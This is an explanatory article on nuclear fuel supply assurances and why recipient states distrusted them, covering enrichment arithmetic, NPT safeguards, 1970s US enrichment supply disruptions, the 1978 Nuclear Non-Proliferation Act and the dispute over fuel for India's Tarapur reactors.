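# Nuclear fuel supply assurances and why recipient states distrusted them

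## What is a nuclear fuel supply assurance, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A nuclear fuel supply assurance is a promise that a state which buys reactor fuel abroad will keep receiving it even if its political relations with the seller worsen. The promise can take the form of a long-term contract, a stockpile (a "fuel bank"), or a second supplier's commitment to step in for the first. Exporting governments have usually offered these assurances to discourage buyers from building their own plants to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. A plant that makes reactor fuel this way can also make the explosive material for a bomb.

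For a buyer, a nuclear power station is a very large investment that stands idle without fuel, and only a few countries sell the fuel. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Managing the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a 2012 briefing for the US Congress, securing fuel is a major justification for national enrichment plants, so proposals to discourage new plants have concentrated on other ways of guaranteeing supply. These proposals assume that a state that no longer fears a cutoff has no reason to enrich uranium itself, which is true only if that fear was its reason for wanting to enrich.

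### From mine to reactor

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain a chain reaction in an ordinary reactor. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and about 1% heavier. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to 3 to 5% uranium-235, though a minority, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural uranium.

Making the fuel takes several industrial steps, often in several countries. A mill crushes the ore and extracts a uranium oxide concentrate known as yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant feeds the gas through thousands of spinning centrifuges. In each machine the heavier molecules drift towards the wall, and the gas near the axis, very slightly richer in uranium-235, passes on to the next.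 The plant produces low-enriched uranium (LEU), which contains less than 20% uranium-235, and a depleted remainder called tails. A fabrication plant then turns the LEU back into an oxide, bakes it into ceramic pellets, seals the pellets in metal tubes and bundles the tubes into fuel assemblies.

The tonnages below come from the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview* and are for one year's operation of a 1,000-megawatt reactor on fuel enriched to 4.5%. The description of the suppliers comes from the International Peace Institute's *Nuclear Energy, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament* and dates from 2010.

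| Step | Product | One reactor, one year | Who sells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and milling | Yellowcake | 249 tonnes | Eight companies, with over 80% of world output in 2007 |
| Conversion | UF6 | 312 tonnes | Five companies, in Canada, France, Russia, the UK and the US |
| Enrichment | Enriched UF6 | 35.9 tonnes (24.3 of them uranium) | Four companies, in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, the UK and the US |
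| Fabrication | Fuel assemblies | 27.6 tonnes of uranium oxide | Major exporters in five countries, smaller plants in more than ten others |

A supplier state can stop the fuel at any of these steps because the material crosses borders and each export needs a government's approval. The effect depends on the step. Up to the end of enrichment, the material is fungible, so one seller's LEU works as well as another's. *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a report by experts from 26 states convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency, cites a Finnish power plant that within two years had bought uranium from mines in seven countries and enrichment from three companies, so no single seller could have shut it down. But the world has only four big enrichers, and a state on bad terms with two or three of their governments has few sellers left.

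Stockpiling fabricated fuel for every possible customer is impractical because designers tailor each assembly to one reactor's core and operating history. A state with a guaranteed supply of LEU could therefore still lack fuel assemblies that fit its reactor.

Exporting states commonly keep some control over nuclear material after delivery through "prior consent" rights, which require the buyer to get their approval before doing certain things with it, such as transferring it to another country. Uranium that has passed through three countries on its way to the reactor may be subject to conditions set by all three.

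A reactor can keep running for months after its supplier cuts off fuel. The core of a 1,000-megawatt reactor holds about 75 tonnes of LEU, and operators replace roughly a third of it every 12 to 24 months, typically every 18. If the supplier refuses the next reload right after a refuelling, the utility has about 18 months before the reactor runs short. If the refusal comes just as refuelling is due, it has almost no time. A spare reload in storage gives the utility longer in either case.

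Operators remove the spent fuel after about three years in the core, when it is hot and intensely radioactive. About 1% of it is plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Reprocessing plants dissolve the spent fuel in acid and separate the plutonium and leftover uranium for re-use. Because plutonium can also be used in weapons, reprocessing raises the same worry as enrichment, and exporters have often asked buyers to give up both. Most supply assurances, however, concern enriched uranium.

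### Why enrichment is the sensitive step

The trade measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), a unit of effort rather than of material. Let P, T and F stand for the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f for the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears on the way, so F = P × (p − t) / (f − t), and T = F − P. The work required is then

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x / (1 − x)].

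The function V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and grows as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so the formula measures how much the plant has separated them.

If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711% and the plant leaves 0.25% in the tails, one kilogram of reactor fuel at 4.5% needs 9.22 kg of feed and leaves 8.22 kg of tails. The three terms then come to 2.78 + 48.98 − 44.89, or about 6.9 SWU. A large reactor uses about 20 tonnes of such fuel a year, which takes about 137,000 SWU to produce. The World Nuclear Association gives annual fuel use as 24.3 tonnes for a typical existing design and 16.85 tonnes for newer ones that get more energy from each tonne.

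The same plant could instead make weapons material enriched to 90%. Each kilogram would need about 195 kg of feed and, by the formula, 208 SWU. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) sets the "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium (HEU, 20% or more) at 25 kg of contained uranium-235, roughly the amount from which the agency cannot rule out somebody making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of HEU, which takes about 5,800 SWU to produce. Dividing 137,000 by 5,800 gives just under 24, so a plant sized to feed one power reactor could make material for about two dozen weapons a year. Raw material would be no obstacle, since a significant quantity takes 5.4 tonnes of natural uranium, while the reactor takes 184 tonnes a year.

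In the May 2026 explainer *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren reaches much the same result from slightly different assumptions. With 5% enriched fuel and 0.3% tails, he estimates that the reactor needs 146,000 SWU a year, the output of about 2,900 modern centrifuges. He allows 50 kg of HEU for a crude gun-type bomb and about half that for an implosion weapon, so the same enrichment work could supply about 15 gun-type bombs or 30 implosion weapons.

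An enrichment plant with a capacity of 5,800 SWU a year would meet only about two weeks of a large reactor's annual needs. It would be commercially pointless, but it could still produce one significant quantity every year.

Making reactor fuel also takes much of the enrichment work needed to make weapons material, because most of the effort goes into removing uranium-238 at the start, when there is most of it. Of the 195 kg of natural uranium needed to produce one kilogram at 90%, only about 21 kg remain once enrichment reaches 4.5%. Holdren calculates that producing low-enriched uranium (LEU) at 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach 93%. *HALEU Some Safeguards Implications* (2024), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), gives a lower figure for the work that remains. It estimates that producing a significant quantity takes 5,370 separative work units (SWU)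 from natural uranium but only 835 from 5% LEU, or 16% of the effort. The two estimates seem to differ because they assume different amounts of uranium-235 left in the waste. Holdren assumes 0.3%. The separative work formula gives a figure close to VCDNP's if the waste contains about 2%, which takes less work but uses 50% more LEU. A state with a large stock of LEU and little time would choose to leave more uranium-235 in the waste.

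A commercial plant with this capacity cannot simply switch to making 90% enriched uranium. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, weapons uranium requires plants specially designed to produce it, so the operator of a fuel plant would have to rearrange the centrifuges or pass the material through them repeatedly, and inspectors might well notice. Still, much depends on this further enrichment. In its planning figures, the IAEA allows 3 to 12 months for a state to turn LEU into finished metal weapon components, but only 7 to 10 days if it starts from HEU metal.

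### The treaty, the inspections and the export agreements

The legal setting is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections to check that they comply.

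In return, the non-weapon states got Articles VI and IV. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article IV affirms that every party has an "inalienable right" to pursue peaceful nuclear energy, from research to production and use, on equal terms and as long as it keeps its promises about weapons. It also commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The text does not mention enrichment, and states disagree about whether the right covers it. The expert group of 2005 thought that the treaty would never have been adopted without these two articles. It also reported that many non-weapon states believed the exporters had backed away from their side of the bargain by restricting the supply of fuel-cycle equipment and materials.

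Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Under a comprehensive agreement, often called full-scope, they apply to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities in the state. An item-specific agreement covers only what it lists, such as an imported reactor and its fuel, so a laboratory next door may not be covered. When an exporter that used to require safeguards only on its own deliveries starts requiring full-scope safeguards, it drastically changes the terms of supply for any buyer with unlisted nuclear material or facilities.

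Who owns an enrichment plant matters even when inspectors can watch it, because safeguards can detect and deter misuse but can't physically prevent it. The IAEA claims to offer credible assurance, not absolute assurance. A state can build a plant lawfully, run it for years under full inspection, and then expel the inspectors, leave the treaty and keep the machines. Specialists call this breakout. Because of this risk, some exporters want certain countries to have no enrichment plant at all, even an inspected one.

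Supplier and recipient states usually set the terms of their nuclear trade in a bilateral cooperation agreement, which may limit supplied items to peaceful uses and place named facilities under safeguards. The American version is called a 123 agreement, after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. US law requires one before significant nuclear exports to another country, and Congress has a part in approving it. Individual shipments still need licences after an agreement is in force.

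### Commercial, technical and political interruptions

Fuel deliveries can fail for ordinary commercial or technical reasons. The parties may disagree over price, the buyer may not pay, or the seller may go bankrupt. A plant may also break down, or a cargo may be unable to move. Buyers guard against both kinds of interruption as they would in any other trade, by holding stocks, using several suppliers and signing contracts that share the risk.

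A political interruption occurs when a government stops a delivery that the company is willing and able to make. Supply assurances are meant to cover cases where the government refuses, as the IAEA's experts put it, to gain leverage for reasons unconnected with proliferation. No exporter has wanted to insure a buyer against a refusal made because the government believes the buyer has broken its non-proliferation commitments. In a dispute, the supplier will tend to say that its refusal is about proliferation and the buyer will tend to deny it, even though the distinction is clear on paper. A government that prefers not to refuse openly can also leave a licence application undecided.

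The International Peace Institute judged in 2010 that the market worked well and that political denials of supply were rare. The World Nuclear Association has described a considerable surplus of enrichment capacity in recent years, which should help buyers. The experts of 2005 also thought the market could provide most of the assurance needed, but added that this might not be true for every country. A government that several suppliers distrust at once can take little reassurance from the fact that denials are rare overall.

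### The central exchange, and why it binds so weakly

In the simplest fuel supply assurance, the recipient agrees not to build its own enrichment capacity, and suppliers guarantee it fuel if its normal source fails for political reasons. The expert group sketched a voluntary version in which the recipient would give up sensitive plants for as long as the supply contract ran and accept the strictest current safeguards.

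A fuel supply assurance addresses some motives for building a domestic plant better than others. Apart from weapons, the group listed four reasons a state might want one: less dependence on foreigners, bad experience with existing suppliers, prestige and industrial spin-offs, and the hope of a commercial edge. It thought an outside guarantee would address the first two, but that prestige would need other inducements. A guarantee does not give a state the option of building a bomb, though it might remove the state's excuse for wanting its own plant.

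Even a state that only wants fuel has reason to doubt a promise of supply. Its contract is with a company and binds only the commercial parties, but a government that is not a party to it decides whether the shipment can leave. That government could pass a law guaranteeing delivery, but a later legislature could repeal it. An international agreement would be firmer, though it usually needs national legislation to take effect, and the expert group saw no sign that states holding consent rights would readily give them up.

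If the IAEA gave the guarantee, buyers would still depend on other states. The agency's Board of Governors, which consists of member states, would have to approve any guarantee. The uranium would still come from suppliers, who would first have to waive their rights over it. If the suppliers only pledged stocks on their own soil, the reserve would be, as the experts remarked, in the countries that worried buyers trust least.

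Better drafting cannot solve all of this, because the supplier does not want to be bound completely. Withholding fuel is one of the few penalties it can impose on a buyer that cheats, and an unconditional promise would rule that out. Every assurance therefore comes with conditions, and somebody has to decide whether the buyer meets them. The International Peace Institute identified the conditions of access, and who judges whether they are met, as central to states' disagreements over fuel assurances. For suppliers, the conditions make the offer safe, but recipients see them as preserving the supplier discretion they hoped to escape.

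A supplier can also respond to a broken promise by revoking a licence in a day, while a recipient would need much longer to recover from one. The recipient's reactor will run for perhaps 18 months on the fuel it has, but the expert group estimates that advanced enrichment know-how rests on some twenty years of development, which nobody can reproduce in a few years. A state that kept its side of the bargain and then lost its supplier could therefore not develop its own enrichment before the fuel ran out.

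## How did the United States lose its name as a reliable supplier in the 1970s?

In 1971 almost every utility outside the Soviet bloc that needed enriched uranium bought it from the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a government agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Over the next seven years these customers came to doubt that the United States was a reliable supplier. The AEC stopped taking orders in 1974, fuel exports stopped for months in 1975, and in 1978 Congress attached new conditions to fuel that customers had already ordered. Only the 1978 law was a deliberate use of supply as leverage, and the earlier disruptions came mostly from bad planning and a government reorganisation.

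### How the near-monopoly worked

Until 1971 the United States had supplied about 90% of the western world's reactors and dominated the market for their fuel, according to Squassoni's retrospective, *The 1978 Nuclear Nonproliferation Act*. She attributes the dominance in fuel to the government pricing enrichment below the cost of production and discouraging other countries from building plants. The Atomic Energy Commission already owned three enrichment plants, built for the weapons programme, while a newcomer would have had to finance its own from scratch. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, adds that Washington could set prices and conditions freely as long as the monopoly lasted.

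In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to encourage some enrichment abroad, but it offered the Europeans only gaseous diffusion, an older method that pumps uranium gas through porous barriers and uses enormous amounts of electricity. American firms would have had access to the classified centrifuge, which needs about a twentieth as much power. Squassoni writes that the Europeans balked at the offer.

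### Why the order books closed

In May 1973 the AEC began requiring utilities to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery, instead of about one year, and to commit to at least ten years of purchases at whatever price applied on the day of delivery. Utilities whose reactors would need their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

The AEC wanted firmer forecasts of demand, but the deadline produced a rush of requests. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the episode in an early 1975 report. At the end of May 1974, the AEC's Brussels office expected European orders for seven reactors. A month later it had 33 formal requests from Western Europe. GAO could not fully explain the surge, but it cited the oil crisis, which had sped up nuclear programmes, and doubts that Europe's planned enrichment plants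 would be ready on time.

By the deadline the AEC had signed contracts to fuel reactors with a combined capacity of 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Its plants could support 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it ran them differently and used more natural uranium. Even the higher figure left a shortfall of 44,000 megawatts. In 1973 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was already asking whether the agency could fulfil its foreign commitments.

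On 9 June 1974 the AEC suspended the signing of long-term contracts. It made exceptions that month for Egypt, Israel and Iran, because President Nixon had promised them fuel. The other applicants waited until August. Under the AEC's first-come, first-served rule, Japan would have received full contracts for 25 of its 27 requests, and Western Europe for one of its 33. After consulting the State Department, the AEC took six contracts from Japan's allocation and gave five to France, West Germany and Spain and one to Puerto Rico. All 15 domestic applicants and 33 of the 78 foreign ones got standard contracts.

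The AEC offered the remaining 45 foreign applicants "conditional" contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators decided by 30 June 1975, or a later agreed date, that utilities could safely recycle plutonium from spent fuel. The AEC set this condition because it estimated that burning plutonium in American reactors would free enough enrichment capacity for another 44,000 megawatts, almost exactly the shortfall. But this meant that a German or Japanese utility's fuel for a reactor it was about to build depended on an American environmental ruling about reactors in the United States. Squassoni writes that the AEC made existing contracts conditional, but GAO reported at the time that the 45 applicants were still waiting to sign, though they had applied under a policy that promised them equal access.

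Nixon declared that the United States would supply these customers in any event, which on paper made the condition harmless. But the AEC could back the pledge only with a stockpile that would cover a temporary gap and the hope that private companies would build a new plant. The plant would take about eight years to build and cost about $3 billion, and no company had made a firm commitment. Regulators never approved plutonium fuel because the government turned against it. This allowed customers to leave their conditional contracts, and a number did.

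The shortage existed largely because customers had ordered more fuel than they would use. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979) records a July 1979 meeting at which Bill Voigt explained the closure. Voigt was in charge of uranium at the Department of Energy, which by then sold the fuel in place of the AEC. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky asked him whether it had not been clear that nuclear power would grow too slowly for customers to take all they had ordered, and Voigt agreed that it had. In 1975 the government had let utilities postpone or cancel their orders free of charge.

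Voigt attributed Washington's handling of the matter to the campaign to put enrichment in private hands. The government held off building its own plant while it sought passage of the Nuclear Fuel Assurance Act, which was meant to support private investors. The Ford White House called the bill the most important step it could take towards its non-proliferation objectives in a draft letter of September 1976, now in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library. Congress did not pass it. The United States took no new enrichment orders for almost four years.

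### Nine months without exports

In January 1975 the government split up the AEC. A new Energy Research and Development Administration took over the enrichment plants, and the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over export licensing. According to Squassoni, the United States exported no LEU for nine months while the two agencies sorted out their responsibilities and regulations.

This nine-month gap affected reactors that were already running, whereas the closure of the order books affected fuel for reactors that would start up years later. Reactors of the time usually refuelled about once a year, so the gap covered most of a cycle, and a utility whose reload fell due during it needed fuel already in storage. The utility had no dispute to settle or condition to meet that would restore its supply. The reorganisation also left a lasting problem. The commission that now issued the licences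 was independent of the president, so he could promise fuel to an ally but could not order its release.

### The American case for new rules

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Over the next two years West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle, and France contracted to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea. Many in Congress considered the existing rules inadequate. A country outside the NPT could import fuel under item-specific safeguards and save its own uranium for an uninspected plant. It could buy that fuel on much the same terms as a country that had joined the treaty and opened all its nuclear activities to inspection.

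Congress responded with the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* (NNPA), which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. He acknowledged that it would require "adjustments by our friends abroad" and predicted that they would come to accept it. They eventually accepted its central rule. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting governments, made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply.

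The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 also committed the United States, in its opening section, to "confirm the reliability" of its supply to nations with effective non-proliferation policies, an aim the act's critics often overlook. Congress therefore set deadlines for licensing exports. The executive branch normally had 60 days to give its opinion on an export. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had still not acted 120 days after that, the president could usually authorise the shipment himself, subject to review by Congress.

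### What the act required

The act's most troublesome condition was full-scope safeguards, which it required of every non-nuclear-weapon state that wanted an American reactor or fuel. This mattered most to India. The requirement applied only to licence applications filed more than 18 months after the act became law, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave 24 months or more after that date. The president could waive it if refusing a licence would seriously damage non-proliferation or national security, but Congress then had 60 days in session to overrule him.

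The act also extended American consent rights. A buyer needed approval before reprocessing US-supplied fuel, altering spent fuel or passing material to a third country. For reprocessing in a new plant, the Secretary of Energy had to judge that the work would not significantly increase the risk of proliferation. The main test was "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. The consent rights also applied to uranium mined elsewhere and only enriched in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission called the resulting overlap "multiple controls", and an agreement then under discussion with Australia was meant to reduce it.

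Congress also told the president to begin renegotiating existing cooperation agreements immediately, so that they would contain the nine conditions it now demanded of new ones. One gave the United States the right to take back material and equipment if the buyer exploded a nuclear device or ended its safeguards. Each year, the president had to consider whether to turn further conditions into export requirements. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review ordered by the act, warned that this annual requirement might add to foreign fears that the rules could tighten at any time.

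The act preserved existing contracts, licences and agreements according to their terms, and allowed cooperation under the old agreements to continue. But each shipment needed a licence, and the commission could grant one only if the shipment met the law in force on the day of its decision.

A utility in a country that accepted safeguards only on imported fuel might have signed a contract in 1974 for deliveries from 1980. In 1980 the contract is still valid, the utility's payments are up to date and the fuel may be ready, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to refuse the export licence unless the utility's government opens every other peaceful nuclear facility in the country to inspectors. The utility cannot meet this condition because it does not own those facilities. It can complain that it has not received the fuel it bought, even though Washington can say that it has broken no contract.

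### The fuel authority that never came

In exchange for the stricter rules, Congress offered a better guarantee of supply. It directed the president to seek the creation of an International Nuclear Fuel Authority, which would allocate fuel under agreements with suppliers and buyers, and to propose an interim stockpile of low-enriched uranium (LEU) within six months. The stockpile could hold enough fuel to produce up to 100,000 megawatt-years of energy, which would run a hundred large reactors for a year.

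States would get fuel in return for limits on their own enrichment. The benefits would go only to non-nuclear-weapon states that accepted full-scope safeguards, made no nuclear explosives, set up no new enrichment or reprocessing plants under their own control, and put any existing ones under international auspices.

The international fuel authority and the stockpile were never created. GAO's 1981 review found that other exporters did not want an international body competing with them for customers, and that some feared buyers would control it because they outnumbered the exporters. American officials had turned to a smaller scheme to help buyers whose contracted fuel failed to arrive for reasons other than a non-proliferation violation, but it did not settle what counted as a genuine need or who would decide. The issue had also become much less urgent because a surplus of enrichment capacity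 was widely expected in the mid-1980s. The U.S. Code still requires the president to pursue the authority.

The new conditions needed only American action, while the compensation needed other countries' agreement. Buyers therefore got the first without the second.

### Allies under pressure

Canada acted before the United States. In January 1977 it suspended uranium shipments to Japan and the European Community because they had not yet accepted its stricter post-1974 terms, which included a say over reprocessing. Deliveries resumed about a year later, after both had made concessions. Canada had good reason to be strict, since India had used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, but the embargo affected countries that had no part in that test.

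Japan had a second dispute that year, over the reprocessing plant it had built at Tokai. The plant was meant for spent fuel that was mostly of American origin, and Japan's agreement with the United States required both governments to determine that the plant could be safeguarded effectively. In April 1977, when the plant was about to start, Carter announced that the United States would indefinitely defer commercial reprocessing at home, and his administration pressed other countries to do the same. After months of talks, the two governments agreed in September that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over two years. Japan had joined the NPT in 1976 and accepted inspections at all its nuclear facilities, a condition India would later refuse, but it still needed American permission to run a plant it had paid for.

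The United States had no veto over reprocessing under its agreement with Euratom, the European Community's atomic energy organisation. The NNPA gave Euratom 30 days to agree to renegotiate. If Euratom agreed, trade could continue for another 23 months, and after that by yearly presidential extension. Euratom did not agree in time, and the officials at the 1979 meeting recalled that some of its fuel was held up for three or four months. GAO thought the yearly extension was an irritant that might serve no useful purpose. The two sides did not conclude a new agreement until 1995.

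The Carter administration also tried persuasion. It launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which 66 countries met from October 1977 to February 1980 to study the links between civil nuclear power and weapons. The participants concluded that a competitive market with several sellers was the best assurance of supply, and that an emergency network or fuel bank could support it. They also wanted governments to agree on changes to export conditions, a mild rebuke to Canada and the United States. The IAEA set up a Committee on Assurances of Supply to pursue these ideas, but its members never agreed on a scheme.

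Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, points out in *Multilateral Nuclear Fuel Supply Guarantees and Spent Fuel Management* that no state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement has ever had to shut down a power reactor because a supplier denied it fuel. But he also observes that many utilities had not forgotten the mid-1970s, when their only enrichment supplier refused new orders or set highly restrictive terms.

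### Did American unreliability create Urenco and Eurodif?

Europe's enrichment companies were founded before the American order books closed, so they did not result from these shocks. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty behind Urenco, their joint centrifuge venture, in March 1970. France and its partners formed Eurodif, which used gaseous diffusion, in 1973. The founders wanted to escape dependence on a single seller. In early 1974, European utilities were already avoiding long American contracts because they hoped to buy from the two newcomers. Squassoni judges that American difficulties a few years later "validated" the founders' decision.

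The shocks helped the new companies find customers. By mid-1979 the operators of six German reactors and one Spanish reactor had ended American contracts worth about $1 billion. The German customers had switched to Urenco and the Spanish one to Eurodif, although both suppliers charged $20 to $30 more per SWU than the American price of $88.65. Voigt said German utilities had told him individually that they worried about getting their fuel out of the United States. One said it would be legally liable if it failed to deliver electricity.

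Buyers' willingness to pay about a quarter more elsewhere overstates their distrust of the United States as a supplier. Voigt accepted that the German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, and Spain was a partner in Eurodif. Voigt was also asking the commission for five-year export licences at the time, so he had an interest in stressing the licensing problem. The Department of Energy counted four more lost German and Spanish contracts in which the customer had cancelled or delayed the reactor. The eight-year notice and fixed quantities would have driven some buyers away even if they had trusted the supplier.

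The United States first responded by planning to expand its enrichment plants, and in 1978 it began taking new orders again under more flexible contracts. GAO thought more capacity would not address foreign customers' main worry, which by then was delays and uncertainty in licensing. By 1981 the government was running its enrichment plants at about 40% of capacity.

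## What happened to the fuel for India's Tarapur reactors?

In April 1981 India was still waiting for a shipment of uranium that President Carter had approved ten months earlier. The uranium was for two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, that American firms had built and the United States had promised to fuel until 1993. The reactors never shut down for lack of fuel, because other countries supplied it, but they ran well below capacity for years. When the two governments negotiated a new nuclear agreement between 2005 and 2008, India wanted written protection against another cutoff.

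### The bargain of 1963

*The Issue of Whether to Ship Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the record of two days of U.S. Senate hearings on the dispute, sets out the terms of the 1963 agreement. The United States agreed to sell India all the enriched uranium the reactors needed over their estimated 30-year life. India promised to use no other country's fuel in them, to accept safeguards, to reprocess the spent fuel only with American agreement, and to use everything it received for peaceful purposes. The United States could also veto transfers to third countries and buy any plutonium that India did not need for civil use. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

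The agreement also limited India's stock of enriched uranium to one full loading of the station, plus whatever both governments thought necessary for "efficient and continuous operation". India had therefore given up both a second supplier and a large reserve, the usual precautions of a fuel buyer. India made all of Tarapur's fuel assemblies at a plant in Hyderabad, but the plant depended on American uranium.

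### Whose material was in the 1974 device?

The plutonium in India's 1974 nuclear device came from CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied research reactor, not Tarapur. But the United States had supplied CIRUS with heavy water under a contract that limited it to peaceful uses. Heavy water slows neutrons so that natural uranium can sustain a chain reaction. The Indian ambassador said that the device's material, technology and personnel were entirely Indian. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor, told the senators that this was a lie and that the State Department had at first supported it. By 1980 the department itself wrote that India had "most likely" used some American heavy water.

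India also argued that a peaceful explosion broke no promise about peaceful use. Washington had rejected this reading in a diplomatic note four years before the test. Kerr (2011) reports in *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*, a briefing for Congress, that American documents from the early 1970s also show Washington telling India that it considered such explosions prohibited. India therefore knew the American view, although a note from one party does not amend a contract.

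After the 1974 test, the United States obtained an explicit commitment that India would use Tarapur's fuel only at Tarapur. As far as the State Department knew in 1980, India had kept this and its other obligations under the 1963 agreement. India had reprocessed none of the more than 200 tons of fuel it had received, and all of it remained under safeguards. Any promise India may have broken in 1974 concerned another reactor.

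### How two shipments missed the deadline

Deliveries became irregular well before Congress changed the law. *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record of proceedings in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, records that the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, traced the first delays to new American procedures in 1975. In September 1976 the two governments agreed on a delivery schedule based on a report by two American experts, but each shipment needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1978 the commissioners split 2–2 on one application, and the decision passed to the president and Congress. In March 1979 the commissioners approved another application by 3–2.

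By then India's agent had filed, on 20 September 1978, the first of two applications that would decide the matter. It filed the second on 17 August 1979. Each was for 19,858.8 kg of uranium enriched to at most about 2.7%, roughly a year's supply. The total was 39.7 tonnes, though American officials and newspapers usually spoke of 38 tons.

The State Department recommended approval of the 1978 application in March 1979. The commission sent back questions about India's nuclear programme, which the department answered in July. On 15 August the commission asked how a change of government in India affected the case. The reply came almost nine months later, on 7 May 1980. By then the NNPA's two-year grace period had expired, on 10 March, and India still had several facilities outside international safeguards.

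The commission's general counsel, Leonard Bickwit, wrote that the executive branch had spent months negotiating with India over full-scope safeguards before it gave its views, and he did not regard the lateness as a bureaucratic error. The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980), a short news report, also describes Washington as resisting the requests while it negotiated. The Carter administration thus held back fuel as a bargaining tool, and India missed the deadline during the negotiations.

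State Department lawyers and Bickwit disagreed about whether the deadline applied. The act imposed full-scope safeguards on earlier applications if the first export "would occur" after the grace period. The department's lawyers took this to mean the export date the applicant had reasonably planned, and both Indian applications had specified dates before 10 March. Bickwit took it to mean the actual export date. Otherwise, he argued, an application to export highly enriched uranium to South Africa, pending since 1975, could escape the rule however long the government delayed it. The department replied that Congress had removed a fixed cutoff from earlier drafts and had only wanted to stop exporters from filing years' worth of orders just before the deadline.

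Bickwit called the State Department's position "not defensible", which overstated the clarity of the law. Two months earlier, another senior lawyer at the commission had considered the same legal wording in a Spanish case and found the question "extremely close", with sound arguments on both sides.

On 16 May 1980 the commission ruled that it could not issue the licences. The vote was 4–0, and the absent fifth commissioner said he would have joined the majority. The commissioners cited the missing safeguards and India's position that it was bound by the 1963 agreement only while American supplies continued. They could not treat India's assurances as reliable if another delay might end them. They took no position on whether the president should send the fuel anyway.

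### Carter's order and the votes in Congress

On 7 May, before the commission ruled, the administration had announced that Carter was prepared to overrule it, and he did so on 19 June. During his 1976 campaign he had accused the State Department of acting as India's "chief advocate and apologist", a remark that one senator read back to Carter's officials at the hearing.

Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, argued that if the United States refused, India would consider itself free to reprocess the American fuel, end the inspections and use the plutonium as it wished. No country had ever withdrawn a facility from IAEA safeguards. The Soviet Union had offered to supply Tarapur, and had just sold India $1.6 billion of arms on generous terms. The administration also wanted better relations with India because Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and a revolutionary government ruled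 Iran.

Commissioner Victor Gilinsky replied that the argument about plutonium would justify shipping fuel until 1993 whatever India did, because every delivery would add to the spent fuel in India and so to the fear of losing control over it. "If we are now worried about 100 bombs' worth of plutonium," he said, 200 would be twice as worrying. Senator John Glenn, the act's main sponsor in the Senate, feared that other countries would demand the same exemption. Christopher assured him that the shipments would set no precedent for applications filed after the September 1979 cutoff, but would not rule out supplying India again.

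Congress could block the order only if both houses voted against it. According to Kerr, the House voted to disapprove, but a similar resolution failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 48.

The Senate vote did not restore normal supply. In April 1981 Rao told parliament that the shipment due in 1979 had arrived but the one due in 1980 had not. Another application, from September 1980, was still undecided. India had asked for an assurance of uninterrupted supply for the rest of the agreement. The US government replied formally that the agreement made an assurance unnecessary, and informally that further fuel would be hard to provide under the new US law.

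### Could an American statute change the agreement?

Rao told the Lok Sabha that India regarded the 1963 agreement as having the force of a treaty, because both governments had completed their constitutional procedures for it, and that a later domestic law could not apply to it retroactively. He called full-scope safeguards an "extraneous" condition to which India had never agreed, and said some of the delays had been so long that they almost amounted to default.

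At talks in Washington on 16 and 17 April 1981, American officials answered that existing US laws bound them and they could offer no hope of further fuel. They suggested ending the agreement amicably as one possibility. Rao insisted that the United States had not ended the agreement unilaterally and could not do so.

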